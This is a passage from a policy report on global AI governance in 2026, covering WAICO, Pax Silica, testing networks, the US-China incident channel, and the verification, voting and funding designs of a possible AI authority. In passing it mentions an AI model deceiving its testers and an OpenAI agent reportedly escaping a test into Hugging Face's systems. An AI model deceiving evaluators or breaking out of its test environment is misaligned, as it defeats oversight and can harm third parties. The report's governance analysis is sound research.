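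SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* counts 16 of WAICO's 37 signatories in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Iran and Serbia. Neither the United States nor any of its close allies has signed. India sent officials to the conference that followed the ceremony but stayed out of the organisation, partly because it worries about Chinese influence over critical technology, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World.

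The agreement provides for a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups. WAICO's tasks include training, research and matching countries that need AI with suppliers. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI. WAICO's announced functions do not include inspection. In the summer of 2026 WAICO was still settling its leadership, and Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), said little was known about its funding or how it would work. The Council's voting rules will matter a great deal, because if members could outvote China, they would have some answer to the charge that Beijing controls the organisation.

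Beijing defends WAICO by arguing that a few rich countries and companies should not decide the future of AI by themselves. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and criticised the "overstretching" of national security. The UN panel's figures on computing power support Beijing's complaint that AI is concentrated in a few hands, though China is the second-largest beneficiary of that concentration. Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

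Critics disagree about what WAICO is for. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that China would use it to make state control of information seem normal, through training courses and technical standards as much as through formal rules. Before the signing, *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) predicted that Beijing would use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Blablová thinks WAICO mostly combines aid that China already gives country by country. This fits what Beijing has announced so far, which is mainly training, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system.

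Ten of WAICO's 29 founders were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise underestimated WAICO's appeal in Africa, dismissing it as largely an exercise in optics, with few African members. Signing does not mean the founding governments accept China's ideas about AI, and Basu expects developing countries to keep working with China, the EU and the United States at once.

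WAICO could do useful work on safety. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier than Western ones to trick into giving harmful answers, and suggests that WAICO could encourage stricter testing. But WAICO could not credibly inspect Chinese companies from a headquarters in China, even if its staff were fair. Under its AI Action Plan, the American government aims to "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies", so it is unlikely to entrust American companies' secrets to a body that China founded.

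### American partners and their testers

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and other things that AI depends on. Its members sign a declaration that is not legally binding. Ten more members, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

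One of Pax Silica's first projects is a system for speeding chips and minerals through customs, which Panama will try out. The group does not write safety rules or test models. Several participants in the July discussion asked what it offered its members, because it had published no framework or roadmap.

Many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American AI. In June, an American export-control order had forced the AI company Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. A host institution that depended on American models or chips could lose them in the same way, even if it had no dispute with Washington.

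A better model for an AI authority's technical work is the network of national institutes that test advanced AI. The United States brought it together in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine other founders: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. At about that time, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's AI model Llama 3.1. Because Meta had already released it for anyone to download, they could compare results without asking the company for secrets. Britain has coordinated the network since late 2025, when its members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

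China does not belong to the network. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The network and the association would be well suited to testing released models together.

Testers in the network have no right to enter a company. The American institute has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the companies signed them voluntarily. President Trump's order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release if the company consents, and rules out compulsory licensing. An international inspectorate would therefore ask more of American companies than their own government does.

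The American and Chinese groups overlap a little. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the testing network. A country can therefore take part in both camps, though none of these memberships required Kazakhstan or Kenya to guard anyone else's secrets.

These memberships also complicate the search for a host country. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have signed the Pax Silica declaration, and Austria is connected to the group through the EU. Beijing might object less to a supply-chain agreement than to a military alliance, but each of these countries would have to explain how it could be impartial about chips while belonging to an American group that exists to secure them.

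### What Washington and Beijing have agreed directly

For the first American-Chinese talks on AI, in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the delegations differed because Beijing seemed to value the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, whereas Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

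The two governments agreed to resume talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, to be held in September. Economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about risks and warning each other early of threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News).

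During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the presidents established a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither defines an incident. An AI agent that broke into a foreign computer network would presumably count, but a model that deceived its testers and harmed nobody might not. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

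Each side had doubts about the other's motives. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, and predicted that it would tighten controls on China anyway. A commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing was more critical of the Chinese government, noting that it had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape most of the discussion.

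Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in either government's written statements. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

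The accounts are compatible, but they commit the two governments to different things. A general could be "involved" in an airstrike by approving a list of targets that AI had drawn up, and military lawyers disagree about whether that amounts to human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more but is less well documented.

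According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, promises by leaders may achieve little if neither country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. The presidents' support then "produces a channel rather than a process". The problem is worse in the United States, where many senior officials leave whenever the presidency changes hands.

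### Britain's proposal

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's year as G20 president. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control.

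The G20 has some advantages as a place to start. The United States and China both belong to it, along with India, which stayed out of WAICO, and Brazil and South Africa, which joined. China signed the declaration on AI risks at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. But the G20 has no permanent secretariat and the country in charge changes every year, so if the compact is to provide independent checks, another body will have to carry them out.

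Britain could not easily do so itself, because it is an American ally, a member of Pax Silica and the coordinator of a testing network that excludes China. It might still broker an agreement, as Pakistan, a friend of both sides, did for Kissinger in 1971. Washington will probably be the harder test for the compact. Trump told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

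### How the candidates compare

| Body | Do both powers take part? | Power to inspect | Location | Main charge of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts from both, but the United States voted against it | None | Secretariat in a UN office in New York | Its funders are rich countries and a fund built on technology money |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, though the United States sent only working-level officials | None | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 | Washington sees it as a step towards UN regulation |
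| WAICO | China only | None announced | Shanghai | It spreads Chinese influence and standards |
| Pax Silica | United States only | None | Run from Washington | It rewards countries for siding with the United States |
| Testing network | United States only | None, companies volunteer | National institutes, with Britain coordinating | It is a club of American partners |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Yes | None | No permanent seat | Two powers settle matters that affect everyone |
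| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Both are in the G20 | "Independent checks", with no inspectors named | No seat | Its sponsor is an American ally |

The bodies with staff and members each lack the membership or support of one of the two countries, and the channel that both countries support has no staff of its own. Governments could combine features of both. For example, the UN might lend an AI authority its legal status and pension scheme, while a separate board that included the United States and China controlled the authority's inspectors. Similarly, the IAEA reports to the UN but has its own members, budget and board. An AI body set up this way would not satisfy a US government that objects to any global authority, but it would avoid asking that government to obey the General Assembly.

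### Does a direct channel make a neutral host unnecessary?

For warnings between the two governments, a direct channel is probably better than a neutral host, because it is faster and no third party could leak the warning. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, without asking another country to run it. From 1972 their officials also met in a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss complaints about the SALT agreements. They chose to meet in neutral Geneva, but the commission had no Swiss members and gave no verdicts.

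A direct channel can build some trust. Suppose American intelligence independently learns of four serious AI incidents in China in one year, and China has reported all four through the channel. If China had been reporting only half its incidents, chosen at random, the chance that it would have reported all four would be about 6%. Washington would therefore have reason to think that China was reporting most of its incidents. The evidence would be weaker if China could guess which incidents the Americans already knew about and reported only those.

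But either government can stop answering the other. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. If an AI emergency happened during a crisis over Taiwan, both countries would most need to talk just when one of them might be most tempted to refuse. A standing body could keep receiving technical reports from both sides while their politicians were not speaking, much as the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal kept working despite hostility between those two governments.

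Other countries also have a stake in the information shared through the channel. The Tsinghua commentary cites a recent accident as a reason for Washington and Beijing to communicate more. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. If an American or Chinese agent got into a Brazilian hospital's systems in the same way, Washington and Beijing might discuss it through the channel without telling Brazil. Countries that learned of such incidents months later would have good reason to resent an arrangement that the two largest AI powers had made for themselves.

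The need for a host becomes much stronger if the two governments move from warnings to limits on training AI. For a deal between only two countries, it might be enough for each to send inspectors to the other, as the superpowers did under the INF Treaty. But a limit would be of little use if companies could train their models in a third country. Other states would have to join and be inspected too, and they are unlikely to accept inspection by Americans or Chinese alone.

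The channel may not grow into such a body; the 1963 hotline never did. The channel is more likely to do so if the two governments give a third party a small role early on. They could ask an office in Geneva or Singapore to keep a dated, encrypted copy of every incident report, which the office could read only with keys from both governments. If Washington and Beijing later disagreed about who had warned whom, they could open the copy together. A leak or a lost file would do little harm at that stage, and a clean record would count in the office's favour later.

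## How far can technical verification replace trust in the inspectors?

Technical methods could replace much of the trust states would otherwise have to place in inspectors, but only at data centres the inspectors know about. A computer can examine a rival's secret records and report only "yes" or "no". Its owners can then wipe its memory, which they can't do with a human inspector. But states would still have to trust whoever builds and guards that computer. Rivals have good reason to ask who makes the instruments, because American technicians in Iraq reportedly hid antennas in equipment they had built for the UN's inspectors.

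### What would inspectors have to check?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Has a country accurately described how it used its AI chips? Did the models, data and code it declared follow the rules, for example by passing agreed safety tests? Did it use its known data centres for any work it did not declare? Does it have undeclared data centres or large collections of chips? A country can cheat if any one of these checks fails, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

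Software is harder to inspect than missiles or uranium. A missile's size and shape reveal its purpose, and enriching uranium takes special equipment and leaves particles that inspectors can collect. The same AI chips can train a banned model one week and forecast the weather the next, and they look the same doing both. It is also much easier for a country to show that it has something than to show that it doesn't.

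Most proposals therefore focus on the chips, which are physical and limited in number. The more of its chips a country can account for, the fewer it has left for a secret project. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register of chips to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material.

### Counting the chips

A register would list every advanced AI chip and its owner. Countries would declare the chips they already had, factories would report new ones, and inspectors would visit a random sample of sites to check that the listed chips were there. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that inspectors could identify each chip by a secret key inside it or simply by glitter glued to its case. They would photograph the glitter, whose random pattern is very hard to copy.

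New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Existing chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but its catalogue of large data centres gives the locations of only 15%.

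Armed forces will object to a list of locations, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing military chips in a shipping container after a joint inspection. The army could then move the container to a secret place while sensors inside kept reporting that nobody had opened it. They call the idea highly speculative. More simply, they advise keeping AI data centres away from weapons and other secret equipment from the start, so that later inspections expose less.

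### Watching power and network traffic

A visit shows which chips a data centre has, but not what they compute. Inspectors could attach power meters and compare the readings with the power the declared work should need. If the owner said the data centre had only answered customers' questions, but it drew far more electricity than that takes, the owner would have to explain the difference. The method is too crude to detect a small amount of undeclared work, which would fall within its margin of error.

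Devices on the network cables could give a more exact record. To protect secrets, they would send inspectors only a "hash" of the data that passed through. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the original. The inspected country keeps the data. If inspectors later ask to check a record, its hash must match the one they already hold, so the country can't change the record without the inspectors noticing.

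Inspectors would not have to check every record. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if one record in 1,000 is false, a random check of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of finding at least one false one, however many records there are in total.

They also propose a design for the device in which the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so the inspected country sees exactly what the inspectors receive and can confirm that only hashes leave. The design assumes that guards make sure every cable passes through the device. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, but does not directly prevent the work.

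Chips could in principle monitor themselves, and some advanced ones already have security features that can certify which code they ran. Self-monitoring would provide the most complete information, but both sides would have to trust the chip's designer and factory. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to check the tens of billions of transistors in a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Accidental flaws are also common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Separate monitoring devices can use older, simpler chips that experts can examine.

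### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors could check how a developer made a model by repeating some of the work. During training, the developer would save copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between them, and give the inspectors hashes of everything. The inspectors would later pick a few stretches of training at random and run them again on chips they trusted. If the records were true, each re-run should end with a model that closely matches the next saved copy, though perhaps not exactly, because large computations spread over many chips don't always repeat perfectly.

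For example, suppose the developer divided the training into 1,000 equal stretches and the inspectors repeated 30 at random, using about 3% of the original computation. If the records for a tenth of the stretches were false and a re-run always exposed a false record, the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Real re-runs are less certain to expose false records. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors would need further tests for records designed to mislead them, and that nobody has fully worked these tests out.

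Re-running also exposes the developer's training data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets, so it has to happen at a site from which neither side can remove them.

### Tests in a sealed facility

Harack and colleagues propose building a neutral data centre for inspections. Both governments would inspect the building and its machines, then monitor them continuously. The inspected country would bring its model and records in encrypted form. The inspectors would bring their tests and keep parts of them secret so that the developer could not prepare the model to pass.

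The computers would check that the records matched the hashes collected earlier, so that the country could not substitute a harmless model for the real one. They would then run the tests, release only the agreed answer, such as a pass or fail for each rule, and delete the secret data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a small version of confidential testing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips.

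Some questions might need human judgement. Harack and colleagues suggest that an expert inside the facility could examine part of the evidence and send out a single yes or no. The expert might then have to agree not to work for any government or major AI company for some years. They also consider making experts live in isolation for years, but think this would not work in most cases.

The tests could be used for spying. If a secret test checked whether a country's military model recognised a particular camouflage pattern, the result would reveal a possible weakness in that country's forces. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. Among other measures, they suggest letting experts from neutral countries see more of the secret tests than either rival may. A neutral party would then still be necessary, though more to check the tests than to judge the results.

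A pass also shows only that the tests found nothing forbidden, but users often discover abilities in a model months after its release.

### Who builds the instruments?

Each method leaves both sides with somebody to trust, though not always the same person.

| Method | Whom the inspected country must trust | Whom the other countries must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and visits | Inspectors, to keep locations secret | Chip makers, to report all they produce |
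| Power and network monitors | The builder, not to add a hidden transmitter | The builder and the guards, to keep readings honest |
| Features inside chips | The designer, not to leave a way in for spies | The designer and factory, to make the features work |
| Re-running training | The guards of the computers that hold its data | The maker of those computers and the analyst |
| Sealed tests | The test writers and the guards | The test writers and the guards |

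Nuclear experts have faced the same problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how inspectors could confirm that a container held plutonium from a weapon without learning the weapon's design. A detector can confirm this from the radiation, but the full measurement also reveals design details. Their solution was an "information barrier", a computer between the detector and the inspector that shows only a green or red light. Experts have demonstrated such devices, but no arms treaty has yet relied on one to check warheads.

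The weapon's owner fears that the inspection device will record too much, while the inspector fears that it will indicate a pass no matter what is in the container. If either side builds the device alone, the other has reason to reject it. The same would be true of a computer that tested AI models.

Joint design is one answer. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same devices, keep them as simple as possible, examine each other's work and oversee the manufacturing. A government that hid a flaw in the common design would have the same flaw in its own data centres. Harack and colleagues also propose publishing the designs and paying outsiders who find faults. Rivalry does not rule out joint design, since American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

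Dismantling a random sample of monitors guards against a builder who departs from the agreed design. Suppose a factory makes 20 monitors, and the two sides take ten apart and install the rest. Each side writes down a secret number, and the two numbers together determine which ten they dismantle, so neither side can steer the choice. A thorough examination would reveal the tampering if the builder had altered all 20, but if only two had been altered, the chance of picking at least one of them would be 76%. Random sampling is therefore more useful when a cheat would have to alter many devices than when one would be enough.

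Two-key custody protects the instruments once they are in place. Each side puts its own lock or seal on them, and nobody opens them unless both sides are present. Baker and colleagues describe a version for the computers that re-run training. The inspectors supply and secure the chips so they can trust the result, and the inspected country protects its secrets by controlling what leaves the room.

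If both sides had to approve each answer before its release, either could block it, as either side could in the Korean armistice teams. The agreement should therefore have the computer release the answer automatically and treat an unexplained refusal to run a test as a violation.

### How soon could this work?

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated that separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. A crash programme to cover a few important data centres might take about a year, and wider coverage one to three years. New features inside chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. They thought detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years of work, largely because armed forces would not want outsiders examining their equipment.

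These estimates assume that governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and note that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their network device in a few months. A device that could withstand American or Chinese intelligence agencies would be much harder to build. The sealed facility is the most doubtful part, and Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one that is secure enough.

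### Hidden data centres and cheaper training

Sceptics reply that none of these instruments can monitor an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten largely agree. They split enforcement into controlling known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites, and expect the last to fail first as dangerous AI requires less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand chips are only about 0.05% of the world total they cite. In the eight proposals they reviewed, finding hidden sites received less attention than controlling known ones.

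More efficient training makes the problem worse. Suppose a hidden data centre would need ten months to train a banned model, and better methods halve the computing required each year. Two years later, the same chips could do it in two and a half months. A six-month search would have been quick enough at first, but would now be too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model of a pause in frontier AI. As computing power grows, a country that secretly continues catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the others less time to respond.

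No instrument solves the problem of hidden sites, as the sceptics say, but some methods help. If inspectors track every new chip, a secret project must rely mainly on chips hidden before the agreement began. Baker and colleagues also point to whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, which could all be in use sooner than the new devices. Large AI projects have involved many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to expose a secret project.

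Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't prevent violations forever. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced AI long enough for countries to prepare defences before others can build it too. That is more realistic than a permanent ban, but an agreement would then need a plan for how its members will use the time.

In the terms of the earlier worked example, good instruments can greatly reduce *s*, the harm from exposed secrets, but hidden sites limit *q*, the chance of catching a cheat in time. Finding hidden sites also depends on human judgement. If an American agency told the inspectors that a Chinese warehouse held undeclared chips, they would have to decide whether to believe it and whether to demand entry. China would have to trust them not to act as agents of the United States, which in turn would have to trust them not to ignore the tip to avoid a quarrel.

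## Which rules on votes, staff and money would rivals accept?

The members of an AI authority need a voting rule for decisions that monitoring devices can't make, such as whether inspectors should act on a tip about hidden chips. They also have to agree on who works for the authority, who pays for it and where it is based. Published designs vary widely on these points, mainly because they differ on how much power the United States and China should have over everyone else.

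### Four designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the oldest and least intrusive design, an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would inspect the companies, and the organisation would check that each country's laws and regulators met a common standard. Members would refuse products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. International staff would inspect a company only if asked by its government, perhaps because that government could not afford its own regulator.

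This arrangement keeps foreigners out of the leading AI companies, but each rival would have to trust the other's regulator. Trager and colleagues would reserve some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology. They would give other seats to technical experts, civil society and states without frontier AI. They left open whether the organisation should belong to the UN, because the great powers' interests conflict more over AI than over nuclear power or aviation.

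Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would put two rivals, the United States and China, in charge. At first, the two countries would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Either could veto decisions by the technical staff, and the two would pay the regular budget. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model took. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer in any member country would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site.

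Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) is about a joint project to build AI, so the voting rules it discusses are about sharing ownership. Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran the first global network of communications satellites. Its members invested and voted roughly in proportion to their use of the network, which initially gave the United States 60.1% of the votes.

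Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this model into a draft treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and eight of its close partners would hold 15% between them. China could join only as a later investor. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The nine founders would hold 67%, just over two thirds, so together they could pass a major decision even if every other country opposed it.

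In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang starts from the equality of states. Huang proposes a treaty body that shares the name WAICO with China's organisation in Shanghai but would have much more power, including the power to set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. All members would have equal standing in its plenary. A separate advisory council would give governments, AI developers and affected communities an equal voice. Members would first sign a general convention, then add stricter obligations in later protocols as they agreed on them.

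| Design | Who votes | Who inspects | Who pays | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A board with reserved seats for leading AI states | National regulators, whom the organisation checks | Not settled | Not settled |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, which must agree | American and Chinese inspectors, with technical staff | The United States and China at first | Not named |
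| Forethought (2026) | Member countries, by share of investment | The project, for large training runs outside it | Investors | Half its computing power in the United States, half in other founders' countries |
| Völkerrechtsblog | All member states equally, in the plenary | The treaty body | Advanced states pay for a technology fund | Not named |

None of the four names a city for its headquarters. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes a lighter proposal for a "neutral technical standards body" whose authorised auditors would test both countries' models, but it does not say who would choose the body's members.

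### A council of fifteen

This report uses a hypothetical council, not taken from any of the designs, to show what different voting rules would do. Five of its 15 seats go to the United States and its friends, five to China and its friends, and five to other countries.

If eight votes are enough, either group needs only three of the five others to overrule its rival. The IAEA's 35-member board decides most questions by simple majority, and Russia and China have recently been on the losing side. In November 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about Iran's uranium and its bombed nuclear sites, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In June 2026 the board again told Iran to account for its uranium and admit inspectors, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA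 board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities*. The same three countries voted against, with 21 in favour and 10 abstaining, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*.

The IAEA's board ignores abstentions when it counts a majority, which helps a united bloc. In the example, if four of the five other countries abstained, the fifth could give either rival a majority of six votes to five.

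But a majority vote cannot make a country admit inspectors. In September Russia and China joined Iran in calling another draft resolution illegal, according to PressTV's *Russia, China join Iran in dismissing IAEA draft resolution* (2026). Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites despite the board's demands. If an AI authority's council outvoted China over a Chinese data centre, Beijing could keep inspectors out too, and it would have less to fear from sanctions than Iran does.

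The members could instead require a majority within each rival's group, meaning at least three of its five votes. Nobody could then overrule either rival, but either could block any decision. The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a similar rule. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. Intelsat had a lopsided version. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had a veto but still needed support from some Europeans.

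The Multilateral Fund's rule works well for spending money on a shared aim but poorly for inspections, because a suspect's friends can block them. The weakness is greater in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires both governments to agree to any inspection of a suspected secret site, so China could veto any visit to a site in China. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country rely on its own intelligence services. Washington could treat a Chinese veto as a warning, but an honest government that feared espionage might also use its veto.

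The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the burden on those who want to stop an inspection. Under Article IX, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

In the 15-seat council, stopping an inspection would take 12 votes. China's group and the five others have only ten votes together, so they would need two more from the American group. The real rule makes stopping an inspection even harder, because neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, but 12 votes are still required. If the United States demanded an inspection in China, China's four friends and the five others would need votes from three of America's four friends.

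The convention also gives the inspected state some protection. That state must get at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive, and it may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. It may turn away an observer from the accusing country, though the inspectors must record the refusal in their report.

The United States, China and Russia all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so rivals can accept, at least on paper, challenge inspections they have no power to veto. The rule is untested because no country has requested such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse one on national security grounds.

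China was more cautious about nuclear testing. During the final test-ban talks in 1996, it wanted the planned organisation's council to approve each inspection in advance by a large majority. The negotiators settled on 30 of 51 votes. The same proportion of the 15-seat council would be nine votes, so one rival's group would need the support of four of the five members outside both groups. The United States and China both signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it.

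An AI authority could use different voting rules for different decisions. The chemical weapons rule suits inspections, where delay helps a state that is cheating. Limiting how many inspections each country must allow would make the rule more acceptable to both rivals. Scher and colleagues suggest 20 challenge inspections a year, but a first agreement might allow only two or three. Changes to the limits on training could require a majority in each rival's group, since neither rival would join if the other's allies could rewrite its obligations. Simple majorities could decide on research projects and routine spending.

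In an emergency, even a willing council might be too slow to change a training limit. Scher and colleagues would let the director change it immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Who would work there?

Hammarskjöld wanted most UN officials to have permanent careers, so that they would not depend on a government for their next job. AI makes permanent careers harder to rely on, because an inspector hired in 2026 might know little about how companies train models in 2036. Secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee, brings in current knowledge, but the employee may remain loyal to the lender. Trager and colleagues suggested a compromise: the governing body would elect staff for limited terms, with quotas for each region.

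OPCW staff can normally stay for no more than seven years, so about a seventh of them have to leave each year even if nobody resigns early. The OPCW reported in 2025 that this limit made it hard to keep the right mix of skills and pass on knowledge. In November 2024 its members allowed the director to rehire former inspectors, which the organisation says has noticeably improved its work. An AI authority could similarly set long but limited terms and offer the best inspectors a second one. It could also bar former inspectors from working for AI companies for a year or two.

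The UN uses a formula to set a target range of staff posts for each country, giving 55% of the weight to the country's share of the budget, 40% to membership and 5% to population. The ranges guide recruitment, but the UN Charter puts competence first. A similar formula would give the most posts to the AI authority's largest payers, which the United States and China would like but other countries might not.

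The make-up of each inspection team matters more than the overall staff totals. Scher and colleagues would require both the accuser and the accused to approve the team for a challenge inspection, which gives the accused another way to stall. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a country must object to individual inspectors before it learns that an inspection is coming, and it can't remove anyone from the team after that.

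Governments do not always make advance arrangements for inspectors, even when a treaty requires them. By May 2025, 144 of the OPCW's 193 members had issued or promised inspectors the required two-year visas, or let them enter without visas. The other 49 offered shorter visas or had given incomplete information or none. Members must also name the places where inspectors may enter the country, and 51 had not done so, according to the OPCW. An AI authority could withhold a new member's vote until its visas and entry points were in place.

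### Who would pay?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the members of the Executive Council pay the regular budget and decide how to divide it. If the United States and China each paid half, either could halve the authority's income by withholding its share whenever it disliked a report. The UN caps any member's share of its regular budget at 22%. The United States pays that maximum, and China pays about 20%.

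Suppose an AI authority spent $200 million a year. If two rivals split the budget equally and one stopped paying, the authority would lose $100 million a year. Under the UN's cap, which limits any member's share to 22%, it would lose at most $44 million. The cap makes it affordable to hold a reserve that could cover the loss for a year. Missed payments could still cause problems, as late American payments have contributed to repeated cash crises at the UN.

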